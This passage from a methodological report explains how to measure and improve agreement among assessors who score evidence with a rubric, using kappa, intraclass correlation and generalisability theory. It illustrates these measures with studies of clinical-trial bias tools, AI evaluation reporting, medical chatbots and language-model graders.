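
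For the 100 items this gives 180/190, or 95%, for "absent" and 0% for "partial". In a risk assessment the rare level is usually the one that leads to action, so the 0% matters most. But it rests on only ten items, so the organisation should have the assessors score more cases that are likely to score above "absent". It must then disclose this selection, because kappa will be higher in such a sample than among ordinary cases, as Bland warns.

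*Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating the policies of scientific journals, sets a good example by reporting overall agreement, agreement for each answer and Fleiss' kappa together.

### Numerical scores

For numerical scores, including totals over many questions, analysts use the intraclass correlation. They divide the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, into three parts. Case variance comes from real differences between the cases. Severity variance comes from some assessors generally scoring higher than others. Residual variance covers the rest, mainly assessors' differing views of particular cases and their inconsistency from day to day.

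ICC for one assessor = case variance / (case variance + severity variance + residual variance)

ICC for the average of k assessors = case variance / (case variance + (severity variance + residual variance) / k)

Suppose case variance is 1, severity variance 0.4 and residual variance 0.6. The ICC is 1/2 = 0.5 for one assessor and 1/1.33 = 0.75 for the average of three. An organisation that records the panel's average should report the ICC for the average. If it calibrates with three assessors but will later have only one score each case, it needs the ICC for one assessor.

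These formulas measure agreement on the actual score. The consistency ICC leaves out severity variance, which raises the figure for one assessor in this example to 0.63. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend the agreement form when a score has to pass a fixed threshold and the consistency form when only the ranking matters. A severe assessor could push several companies below a pass mark without changing their ranking.

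That reasoning holds only if every assessor scores every case. If different people score different companies, a company may rank low because its assessors were severe. Ten Hove and colleagues give a version of the consistency ICC that adds back a share of the severity variance, and this share grows as the overlap between groups of assessors shrinks. When the number of assessors varies between cases, their formulas use the harmonic mean, which gives more influence to cases with few assessors. If one case has two assessors and another has six, the harmonic mean is three, whereas the ordinary average is four.

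Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019, *Intraclass correlation*) advise calculating every single-score form of the ICC, because a consistency ICC well above the agreement ICC shows that some assessors are systematically harsher than others. The organisation should still commit in advance to one form as its headline result.

The ICC is closely related to weighted kappa. If the levels in the 40-item table count as 0, 1 and 2, the agreement ICC for one assessor is 0.78, the same as kappa with quadratic weights.

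### Why pooled domains mislead

Pooling cases from different domains can raise the ICC even if no assessor scores any better. Suppose a panel scores biological misuse and privacy loss on one scale, and within each domain case variance and assessor error (severity and residual variance together) are both 1. The ICC in each domain is then 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. If the domains have very different average scores, pooling the cases adds between-domain variance. If this variance is 4, the pooled ICC is (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 1), or 0.83. The pooled ICC is higher because it also reflects how well assessors distinguish the two domains, even though they are no better at telling one biological case from another.

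Pooling scores across domains can also inflate kappa. For example, two assessors might score at random but know that "absent" is common in one domain and "clear" in another. In the first domain, each gives "absent" to 90% of cases and "clear" to the rest. In the second, each gives "clear" to 90% and "absent" to the rest. Kappa is 0 in both domains, but if they are the same size, the pooled kappa is 0.64.

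This happens with real ratings too. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 that answers patients' questions about their glucose readings. Six senior British diabetes clinicians wrote 144 answers, and the chatbot answered the same questions. Three of the clinicians then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing who had written it, and nobody rated their own. The single-rater ICC for the overall score was 0.272.

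Agreement between raters was only 0.154 for the chatbot's answers and 0.045 for the clinicians' answers. The pooled figure is higher than both because the raters generally preferred the chatbot, whose answers averaged 4.37 against 3.58 for the clinicians. They could hardly tell better answers from worse ones when the answers came from the same source.

The pooled ICC is still right for some purposes. Guo and colleagues wanted to compare the chatbot with clinicians, so the difference between the two was part of what they were measuring. An organisation deciding which of ten biological cases to act on needs the ICC within that domain. If it wants to compare domains, it can treat a difference between them as real only if the same assessors scored both, because panels differ in severity.

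Averaging the domains' separate coefficients can hide poor agreement in one domain behind good agreement in another. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* offers a test of whether agreement is the same in every group, which an analyst can run before combining the coefficients. With few cases per domain, such a test will miss all but large differences, so the report should give each domain's coefficient whatever the test shows.

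### How many assessors a panel needs

Averaging more assessors makes a score more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

ICC for k assessors = k × ICC for one / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC for one)

Guo and colleagues report an ICC of 0.272 for one rater, which implies 3 × 0.272 / (1 + 2 × 0.272), or 0.528, for the average of three. They report 0.529, and the difference is only because 0.272 is rounded. The match only confirms the arithmetic, because both figures come from the same variance estimates. An independent test would require recruiting more clinicians and checking whether their average ratings became as stable as predicted.

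Turned round, the formula gives the size of panel needed for a target:

number of assessors = target × (1 − ICC for one) / (ICC for one × (1 − target))

Guo and colleagues would have needed about 11 raters per answer to reach a reliability of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval for their single-rater ICC is 0.193 to 0.342, so the true number could be anywhere from 8 to 17. Each additional rater improves reliability by less, and reaching 0.9 would take about 24.

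Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes twice as many raters, 22, when they are distinguishing only among the chatbot's answers. The number also varies greatly with the quality being rated. The ICC for one rater was 0.324 for empathy, which requires nine raters, and 0.087 for clinical accuracy, which requires 42. The two sources differed by about one point on empathy and half a point on accuracy, so there was less difference in accuracy to detect. The ICCs therefore don't prove that specialists judge empathy better than clinical accuracy.

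No organisation will hire 42 assessors for one question. Rewriting the question would work better, for instance by listing the errors that lower an accuracy score.

The formula also assumes that assessors make independent mistakes, so a larger panel is no protection against an error they all share.

### Splitting error by source

Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, extends this breakdown to as many sources of error as the data can separate. Each source, such as assessors, questions or occasions, is called a facet. Analysts first run a generalisability study to estimate how much variance each facet contributes. They then use the estimates in a decision study to compare possible designs before paying for any of them.

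Return to the panel with case variance 1, severity variance 0.4 and residual variance 0.6. If each assessor scores some cases again a month later, the analyst can split the residual. Suppose 0.45 comes from lasting differences of opinion about particular cases and 0.15 from inconsistency between occasions. A decision study could then compare these designs:

| Design | Scores per case | ICC for the average |
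|---|---|---|
| Three assessors, once each | 3 | 0.75 |
| Three assessors, twice each | 6 | 0.76 |
| Six assessors, once each | 6 | 0.86 |
| Three assessors, once each, after training halves severity variance | 3 | 0.79 |

Asking the same three people to score everything twice doubles the work for almost no gain, because they bring the same severity and opinions each time. Adding three new people instead helps much more. This ranking could change if the variance were split differently, so the generalisability study has to come first.

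The same reasoning applies to language models. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had a model score each message in online policy discussions three times and combined the results. This is like having one assessor score on three occasions, so it evens out random variation but not any consistent bias. To check the scores in ways that can reveal such bias, Li and colleagues also compared them with those of a different model and had people check 108 messages.

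In generalisability theory, the analyst can also treat risk domain as a facet, estimating the between-domain variance separately and leaving it out when the question concerns cases within a domain. Unlike generalisability theory, Rasch models can identify which assessors are severe, because they estimate each assessor's severity.

### How certain the figure is

The kappa of 0.58 for the 40 items is only an estimate, and another 40 items would have given a different one. Bland gives an approximate standard error:

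standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of items) / (1 − chance agreement)

The standard error here is 0.107. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.37 to 0.79. To narrow the interval to 0.1 either side, the assessors would have to score about 177 items.

For larger panels, software often uses a standard error suitable only for testing whether agreement is above chance. Gwet argues in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that it is invalid for confidence intervals. Zapf and colleagues found in simulations that intervals based on it usually missed the true value too often. They recommend a bootstrap instead, in which a computer draws items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has the same number of items, then recalculates the coefficient. After 1,000 repetitions, the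 middle 95% of the results form the interval. With 200 items, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

When 200 items come from asking 20 questions about each of ten companies, the scores within a company are not independent, because an assessor who misunderstands the company may get all 20 wrong. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole companies, which will usually produce a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

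Most intervals also treat the assessors as fixed, so they show how the coefficient might vary if the same people scored other cases, but not if other people scored the same cases. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, objects that this ignores the variation due to the choice of assessors. Klein describes a remedy that leaves out one assessor at a time and measures how much the coefficient changes, so it needs at least three assessors, the same minimum that Ten Hove and colleagues recommend for an accurate ICC. Even then, assessors who trained together are a poor guide to how other people would score, as the panel that disagreed so badly with Cochrane's reviewers shows.

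Better-than-chance agreement is too low a standard. Bland describes ten analysts who watched videos of families and classified 40 statements as made in the role of adult, parent or child. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, almost 20 standard errors above zero, so the analysts were certainly not guessing, but they still disagreed often. A more useful test is whether kappa exceeds a value the organisation would accept. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial joints, gives a required sample size of 59 scans for testing against a kappa of 0.50. That number depends on how far above 0.50 the researchers expect the true kappa to be, so another panel can't just copy it.

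### The trouble with labels

Reports often describe kappa values in words. The most popular scale, by Landis and Koch (1977), labels values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. Bland prefers a version that replaces "substantial" with "good", and adds that what counts as good depends on how the scores are used.

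The same ratings can also receive different labels. Agreement on the 40 items is "moderate" without weights and "substantial" with them. Guo and colleagues call their single-rater ICC of 0.272 "fair", but *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's scale, on which any ICC below 0.5 is "poor". Labels made for kappa should never be used for AC1, which usually gives higher values.

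Klein describes a stricter way to use such scales, proposed by Gwet. The analyst chooses the highest label that the true value has at least a 95% probability of reaching or exceeding. For the 40 items, the probability that kappa is at least "moderate" is almost exactly 95%, so the label depends on whether "moderate" starts at 0.40 or 0.41. Gwet's method properly accounts for uncertainty, but the boundaries between labels remain arbitrary.

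An organisation can learn more by checking how often disagreement changes a decision. It can calculate each case's overall result from assessor A's scores alone, then from assessor B's, and count the cases where the two results differ. A kappa of 0.6 may be adequate if disagreement moves no case across a decision threshold, but several such cases may make even 0.8 too low.

### Which statistic to use

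Whichever agreement statistic an organisation chooses, it should publish the full table of scores so that readers can calculate the others. For a large panel, it can instead publish the number of scores at each level.

| Situation | Statistic | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Any panel, as a first look | Percent agreement | Looks high when there are few levels or one is very common |
| Two assessors, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa | Falls when one category is rare |
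| Two assessors, ordered levels | Weighted kappa | Name the weights and fix them in advance |
| Three or more assessors, unordered categories, no gaps | Fleiss' kappa | Use a bootstrap interval |
| Three or more assessors with ordered levels, or any panel with missing scores | Krippendorff's alpha | Needs two scores per item; scores missing for a reason can still mislead |
| One level far more common than the rest | Agreement on each level, beside kappa | If AC1 appears as well, don't apply kappa's labels to it |
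| Numerical scores, one assessor per case in future | ICC for one assessor | Estimate it from cases that at least three assessors have scored |
| Numerical scores, panel average recorded | ICC for the average | State the number of assessors |
| Scores compared with a threshold | Agreement form of the ICC | Severe assessors lower it |
| Scores used only for ranking | Consistency form of the ICC | Severity still matters if assessors score different cases |
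| Several risk domains | Any of the above, separately for each domain | A pooled figure can be higher than every domain's own |
| Planning the next panel | Generalisability study, then a decision study | Needs repeat scoring to separate inconsistency from lasting differences of opinion |

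## How much agreement rubrics have produced

The clearest test of whether a rubric raises agreement is to give the same cases to two randomly assigned groups of assessors and the rubric to only one group. Few researchers do this. More often, every assessor uses the rubric and the researchers report a single agreement coefficient, which can't show how well the same people would have agreed without it. The da Costa pilot randomised its raters but changed their training and written instructions at the same time. Most of the other evidence compares the same people before and after a change, or one kind of question with another.

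### Judging bias in clinical trials

RoB 2, the tool for judging bias in clinical trials, is probably the closest thing medicine has to an evidence rubric. Sterne and colleagues designed it partly because assessors using the original Cochrane tool had reached only moderate reliability. An assessor using RoB 2 judges one numerical result, such as a drug's effect on pain after six months, rather than the whole trial, so two assessors can no longer disagree just because one was thinking about pain and the other about mobility.

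For each of five kinds of bias, the assessor answers a set of signalling questions, which are meant to be reasonably factual. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". "Yes" normally means there is firm evidence and "probably yes" means the assessor has made a judgement, but the two count the same. An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which assessors can override if they give a reason. The overall rating is usually the worst of the five.

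The questions still leave a lot to the assessor's judgement. Sterne and colleagues want assessors to answer "no information" only when a "probably" answer would be unreasonable. If an experienced trials unit publishes in a journal with a strict word limit and doesn't describe how it randomised its patients, the assessor is likely to answer "probably yes" to the question about randomisation. STREAM would give no credit for the same omission. The medical rule is sensible, since good trials units rarely botch randomisation, but assessors can easily disagree about which units to trust when the description is missing.

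In 2019, a group led by Silvia Minozzi tested RoB 2 on 70 randomly chosen trials and found low agreement. The trials covered very different topics, so the result said little about how a team would fare on a single subject. The group then tried the tool inside one Cochrane review, on cannabis as a treatment for multiple sclerosis. Four raters with medium to high expertise began with five trials as a calibration exercise. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, in *Reliability and applicability of RoB 2*, report these values of Fleiss' kappa:

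| Kind of bias | What the assessor judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Whether chance alone decided who got which treatment | 0.30 |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | Whether being in a trial changed the care that patients received | −0.15 |
| Missing data | Whether patients with no recorded outcome could distort the result | 0.08 |
| Measurement | Whether knowing the treatment could have influenced the measurement | −0.24 |
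| Selective reporting | Whether the researchers picked this result from several | 0.12 |
| Overall | The worst of the five, in most cases | −0.15 |

Four of the six kappa values are at or below 0.08, and the overall value is slightly worse than chance. Five trials are too few for a precise kappa, but the results still look like a clear failure. Agreement was highest on randomisation, as it was with the original tool. Randomisation is also the kind of bias for which a trial report is most likely to state plainly what the researchers did.

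The raters then wrote an implementation document on how to answer the signalling questions for this disease and these treatments. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) covers all 16 trials in the review, which contained 80 results on seven outcomes. With the document, overall kappa was 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11. The average time per study fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

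In this study, kappa rose only from −0.15 to 0.11 on the five trials that the raters scored both without and with the document, and they had already discussed those trials at length before the second scoring. The study is usually summarised as showing a rise from −0.15 to 0.42, but those figures come from different trials. The raters had the document for the other 11 trials too, so it can't explain why they agreed much more on those. The later trials may have been easier, or the raters may have improved with practice. No group of raters practised for as long without the document, so the study can't separate the document's effect from that of practice.

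*Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane's revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Crocker, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reports how long RoB 2 took in a much larger review, which covered 860 results from 113 studies of services that help older people stay independent. Each study took an average of 358 minutes of staff time, including both reviewers' work and their consensus meeting. When both reviewers had already assessed at least 25 studies, the average was 315 minutes, only 12% less. Practice alone therefore seems unlikely to have cut the cannabis raters' time by three-quarters, although people may learn fastest on their first few studies. Crocker and colleagues published no agreement figures, so it is still unclear whether practice raises agreement.

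Calibrating and writing the document took about 40 hours. If each rater spent that long, and if the document accounts for all of the increase in speed, a rater would recover the time after about 19 studies, three more than the review contained. An organisation that scores dozens of cases every year would save much more time than it spent.

### What an implementation document adds

Crocker and colleagues had to write similar rules, and they describe them in enough detail to show where the agreement probably comes from. One question in RoB 2 is whether the researchers had data for "nearly all" participants, which the team defined as no more than 5% missing. Their first reading of the guidance then put almost every result with more missing data at high risk, including a hypothetical one where 5.1% of patients had died in both groups, which seemed absurd. So they added more cut-offs, and rated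 a result at high risk if more than 45% of the data were missing, if the two groups differed by more than 5% in how many patients were missing or why, or if the reasons for the missing data were unclear.

Two reviewers can apply these rules with a calculator, so they should nearly always agree. But Crocker and colleagues call the 45% limit arbitrary, and another team could defend 30%. The two teams would then disagree about many trials between 30% and 45%, however well each agreed internally. This is how Armijo-Olivo's panel, which had its own decision rules, could agree fairly well internally but hardly at all with Cochrane's reviewers. If scores have to match across organisations, the rubric itself should include the cut-offs, rather than each team setting its own.

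Some rules produce agreement by removing the need for judgement. When patients know which treatment they received and report on their own health, reviewers using RoB 2 have to judge how likely it is that this knowledge affected the answers. Crocker and colleagues worried that they would be guessing, so they rated all such cases "some concerns" unless there was another problem. Reviewers can hardly disagree under that rule, but their ratings also can't show which of these studies are more likely to be biased. The team rated 72% of results as high risk overall, 28% as some concerns and none as low risk.

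### Sixteen annotators and seven social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest agreement on an AI rubric. The study examined what developers and outside researchers report about the social effects of AI models, using the reports that accompanied 186 model releases and 248 later sources, most by third parties. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

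| Score | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the subject, or only generic remarks |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias |
| 2 | A concrete method or result, such as a score on a named test, without enough detail on how the developer got it |
| 3 | Enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation or repeat it |

Two annotators independently scored a random sample of 390 items. Krippendorff's alpha, weighted for ordered levels, was 0.75 for 140 items from release reports and 0.83 for 250 items from later sources. The annotators gave the same score to 85.4% of items and were within one level of each other on 96.2%. They differed by the full three levels on two items, probably because one annotator had missed a passage.

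Both alphas pool all seven subjects, whose typical scores are very different. Half of the release reports scored 0 on sensitive content, but 92% scored 0 on working conditions. In the later sources, third-party evaluations of bias mostly averaged between 2 and 3, while those of financial cost averaged 1.0 for every developer that had any, partly because a rule gives a 1 for technical details, such as the type of chip, from which a reader could estimate the cost. An annotator could therefore match a colleague fairly often just by knowing the subject. Reuel and colleagues don't give an alpha for each subject, and some could be well below 0.75.

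Reuel and colleagues checked whether some annotators were more severe than others, using a statistical model with one term for each annotator's severity and another for each item. In five of the seven subjects, the items varied more than the annotators. For sensitive content, the standard deviation was 1.50 for items and 0.31 for annotators. They interpret this as a sign that much of the disagreement is specific to particular items. That seems to be a misreading, because both annotators' scores for an item share the same item term, so the term captures what they saw in common. The comparison still suggests that general severity was a minor problem for most subjects.

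No group worked without the scoring guide, so we can't tell how much of the agreement it produced. The task also suited a rubric unusually well. Annotators had to find out whether a document contained something, and Reuel and colleagues say they did not assess the quality of the evaluations. The psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies disagreed badly even with a rubric, but they had to judge qualities such as empathy.

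### Where two security assessors parted

The two assessors who scored AI security controls had an even stricter guide, which listed the files that could count as evidence for each control. They each scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects for running AI models, KServe and vLLM. For these 30 pairs of scores, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* gives a kappa of 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. Without weights, kappa is 0.41, and its 95% confidence interval by Bland's formula runs from about 0.15 to 0.67, which is compatible with anything from poor to good agreement.

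The paper includes every score, so agreement on each level can be worked out:

| Level | Times assessor A gave it | Times assessor B gave it | Times both gave it | Agreement on the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (missing) | 13 | 12 | 9 | 72% |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 3 (strongest) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |

Assessors agreed least on level 1, which means that a project has done something about a control but not much. This fits the pattern that assessors disagreed over practices a project describes only in prose. For example, developers might write that they scan their code for vulnerabilities, with no sign of an automatic check that blocks unsafe code. The assessors differed by more than one level only once, when one gave KServe's vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other gave it a 2.

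Some of the disagreements look like consistent differences in how the assessors interpreted the rubric. Assessor A gave both projects a 1 on whether they publish checksums or signatures, which let users verify that a downloaded file is genuine, while assessor B gave both a 0. On plans for responding to a security incident, A gave both a 1 and B gave both a 2. A sentence in the rubric specifying the score for a bare description might have settled several of these items at once, whereas more careful reading would probably not have helped.

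Differences of one level could change the final results substantially, although the framework's designers argue that this is unlikely. The framework gives an attack its highest feasibility rating if any core protection against it scores 0, and seven of the 12 disagreements were about whether a control scored 0 or something higher. The paper does not report repeating the whole assessment with B's scores, which would have shown how many ratings changed.

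### Specific questions and broad ones

A medical AI study offers a rare direct test of whether each case needs its own detailed questions for raters to agree. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested AI co-clinician, an experimental Google system that consults with patients over live video. Ten doctors in training played the patients in 20 scripted scenarios. They had video calls with the system, a simpler version of it, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and human physicians, and scored each consultation immediately afterwards.

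They used two rubrics. A case-specific rubric listed things to check for in each case, each scored from 0 to 2. For back pain, for example, the doctor had to ask about fever, chills and injected drugs, because these can point to a dangerous infection. A universal rubric had the same 14 broad questions for every consultation, such as how empathic the doctor was, each scored from 1 to 5.

For ten scenarios, a second actor repeated all the consultations. Shah and colleagues then compared how the two actors ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime, using Kendall's tau-b. This is 1 if two sets of scores put everything in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Some of the results were:

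| Case-specific rubric | Tau-b | Universal rubric | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items together | 0.915 | Asked about family history | 0.862 |
| History taking | 0.878 | Asked about past medical history | 0.728 |
| Red flags | 0.713 | Showed empathy | 0.438 |
| Physical examination | 0.712 | Explained clearly | 0.144 |
| Triage | 0.545 | Addressed the patient's concerns | −0.063 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the narrower, case-specific items were more reproducible than several of the broad ratings. That is true, but the right-hand side of the table suggests that whether assessors can observe what an item asks about matters more than whether the item is specific. "Did the doctor ask about family history?" is a universal question, and it did better than all but one of the seven case-specific categories. An actor can remember whether the doctor asked, but has to rely on impression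 to judge whether an explanation was clear. This is encouraging for a rubric that has to cover several risk domains, since a question common to all of them can be reproducible as long as it asks about something observable.

The comparison also favours the case-specific rubric for reasons other than wording. Each of its category scores adds up several items, which evens out scoring errors, while each universal rating is a single number. Differences in performance were also larger on some questions than on others. GPT-Realtime earned 18% of the points for physical examination and the physicians earned 73%, so two actors were very likely to rank them the same way. On empathy, AI co-clinician was not significantly better than GPT-Realtime, and the actors had less difference to detect.

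More seriously, the two actors scored separate calls, and a system may have performed better in one than in the other. Low values of tau-b may therefore reflect real differences between calls as well as disagreement between the actors. Having both actors score the same recordings would have avoided this. Shah and colleagues also note that older studies in medical education favoured global ratings, partly because those ratings were more consistent from case to case, so the matter isn't settled.

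The stronger argument for case-specific items is validity. On the universal rubric, AI co-clinician scored fairly close to the physicians for diagnoses and management plans. On the case-specific rubric, it earned only 67% of the points for spotting red flags, while the physicians earned 87%. In a depression scenario, it failed to screen properly for self-harm, which an assessor with only the broad questions could easily have missed.

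### Language models as assessors

A language model can apply a rubric to thousands of cases at little cost, but only a comparison with experts can show whether it applies the rubric as they would. Stable scores are not enough, because a model that gives "partial" to every item on every run has perfect agreement between runs but a kappa of 0 with a panel of experts.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, made that comparison. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, had five models grade four sets of material that experts had already scored:

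- 235 argumentative essays by school pupils, on a scale from 1 to 6
- 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each graded by three biologists with doctorates
- records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, each graded by one such biologist
- 596 answers to harmful requests, scored by how many of three people judged that the model had complied

The simplest method put the whole rubric into one prompt, with a description of every possible score. After adjusting for the length of each scale, its average distance from the experts' scores was 9 to 25 percentage points smaller than that of the baseline graders. The baseline graders were mostly smaller models built for grading, and they received the same kind of single-rubric prompt, so the gain reflects better models and is little evidence of what the rubric contributed.

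Dev and colleagues varied the grading method while keeping the models fixed. Grading consistently got worse when another model broke each rubric into a hierarchy of weighted sub-questions instead of using a single prompt. Checking a list of required points one at a time had no consistent advantage, but it may help small models or suit long lists. The hierarchy's poor performance is not evidence that splitting a judgement into questions is a mistake, because a model wrote the sub-questions, which human reviewers checked and left unchanged.

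The best single-rubric grader agreed with experts at least as well as people without expertise did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. In this small pilot, three administrative assistants graded essays and three research assistants graded biology answers. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now well out of date, and current ones may do better. Dev and colleagues ran each method only once, at a setting that minimises random variation, so the study did not measure consistency across runs.

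### Who writes the model's rubric

The best-controlled evidence that a rubric's content matters comes from a test of language models. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and everyday subjects, and people had already decided which answer in each pair was better. A model had to pick the same answer without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with one written by human experts, while everything else stayed the same. Each human rubric had two to ten yes/no items, which the experts wrote after seeing only the request.

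| Model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Choosing at random would give 50%. Some models did worse than that without a rubric because Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The percentages would be higher on ordinary material. The difference between the last two columns matters more than the percentages themselves, and it is 22 to 28 points for every model. Overall, a model's own rubric was better than none, but usually by only a few points.

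These accuracy figures also affect how often we should expect judges to agree. If two judges are each right 58% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree on about 51% of pairs, barely more than by chance. At 85% accuracy, they will agree on about 75%. Real models tend to share mistakes, so they would agree more often than this.

The models' rubrics failed because they contained the wrong requirements. Depending on the method, they included between 26% and 54% of the requirements in the human rubrics, and more than half of their items matched nothing the experts had asked for. One request was for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which can't be done. The human rubric required the answer to state this. The model's rubric instead required particular software tools, so the model rejected an honest answer and accepted one that falsely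 claimed to handle every query.

Models did worst on safety, where they chose the right answer in only 25% to 39% of pairs using their own rubrics, depending on the model and method. With human rubrics they were right in 89% to 95% of pairs, because the experts had specified when a refusal was the right response. Generating more rubrics didn't help, as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it wrote 32 for each request instead of four. More items from a human rubric did help, and Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.3% when it was given eight instead of two. An organisation that wants to use a model as an assessor should therefore have its own experts write the rubric, even if the model does all the scoring.

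Even with a good rubric, the models were wrong about 15% of the time or more. Some of this error is unavoidable because people also disagree about which answer is better, but the models also made plain errors in applying the rubric. One model recorded that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Another recorded that both answers failed an essential requirement, then picked the one that met more of the remaining items. A simple precaution is to ask the model only for a score on each item, with a supporting quotation, and to let ordinary software apply the rule for combining the scores.

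Both tests involve grading a model's or a pupil's response to one task. A risk assessor instead has to search a file of perhaps hundreds of pages, discard advertisements and repeated claims, notice what is missing, and decide whether the evidence shows marginal risk. Grading biology answers as well as a research assistant does not show that a model can do any of this. Before adding a model to the panel, an organisation should have it score cases that human experts have already scored independently, and calculate its agreement with them separately for each risk domain.

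## Deciding what to do about disagreement

A panel can always average its differing scores or vote on them. Either method produces a number, but if the rubric's wording caused the difference, the same dispute will return with the next case. Before adjudication, the coordinator should therefore find out why the assessors differ on each disputed item, by working through four possible causes in order:

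| Possible cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| They used different evidence | Compare the passages they cite | Complete the evidence file and have both rescore |
| They read the question differently | Ask each to put the question in their own words | Rewrite the question |
| They drew the line between levels differently | Propose a precise rule and see whether both can accept it | Add the rule as an anchor |
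| They hold different values | One assessor understands the rule but thinks it gives the wrong answer | Report the split |

Assessors who have read different pages can seem to hold different values, so it helps to compare what they read and how they understood the question first. Suppose two assessors are scoring the existing defences against AI-written email fraud, and one gives "clear" and the other "partial". Perhaps only the first has seen a table showing how many messages a filter blocks, or the second thought the question was about the AI developer's defences rather than the email provider's. Even if they read the same table and understand the question the same way, they may still differ on whether to trust a figure that the provider published about itself, which an anchor can settle.

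The second assessor might instead object that the filter also blocks many honest messages from small charities, and that a defence with this drawback should not earn full credit. The assessors can't settle how much the drawback matters by consulting a document. But they can each score the item by the other's rule. If they then agree on what each rule implies, they only have to choose between the rules.

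A new anchor has to apply to every case, including those that nobody disputed. Otherwise the panel will have scored some companies under the old wording and some under the new.

### Two reviewers who settled everything

*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes software that helps reviewers apply RoB 2, the medical tool for judging bias in clinical trials. A language model proposes an answer to each signalling question, and the reviewer keeps or changes it. Two reviewers independently used the software on 20 child health trials, with 440 questions in all, and reached a kappa of only 0.40. After they met to reread the official guidance and discuss their differences, they agreed on every question and every rating.

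Chintalapati and colleagues sort the reviewers' differences into four types: over single questions, over the rating for a whole kind of bias, between "yes" and "probably yes", and between "no" and "probably no". These types show where the reviewers differed but not why. The last two don't affect the rating, and the kappa of 0.40 excludes them.

One reviewer leaned towards "some concerns" or "high risk", while the other more often chose "low risk" when the available information seemed sufficient. They mostly applied different thresholds, and the guidance was apparently enough to bring them into agreement.

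Agreement reached through discussion may not last, however. People who meet to reach a consensus usually reach one, and Chintalapati and colleagues don't report a kappa for trials that the pair scored afterwards. A panel should record its decisions as new anchors, then have its members score a few fresh cases alone. If they still agree, the anchors have probably worked.

### Three psychiatrists who could not

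The disagreement among the three psychiatrists who scored 360 chatbot replies is a harder case. Jafari and colleagues calculated a single-rater ICC for each of the eight criteria, and all were below 0.40, their threshold for poor reliability. The ICCs ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply set out the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening.

The psychiatrists also tended to disagree most where a bad reply could do the most damage. The table shows the average distance between their scores and the mean score for the same reply, in points on the five-point scale, for some of the risks:

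| What a bad reply might do | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Reinforce hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Support suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Support self-harm | 0.566 |
| Collude with delusions | 0.564 |
| Support continued drug or alcohol use | 0.482 |
| Punish behaviour linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 0.461 |

Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, although hallucinations rank slightly higher. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), so it is probably real but could be tiny.

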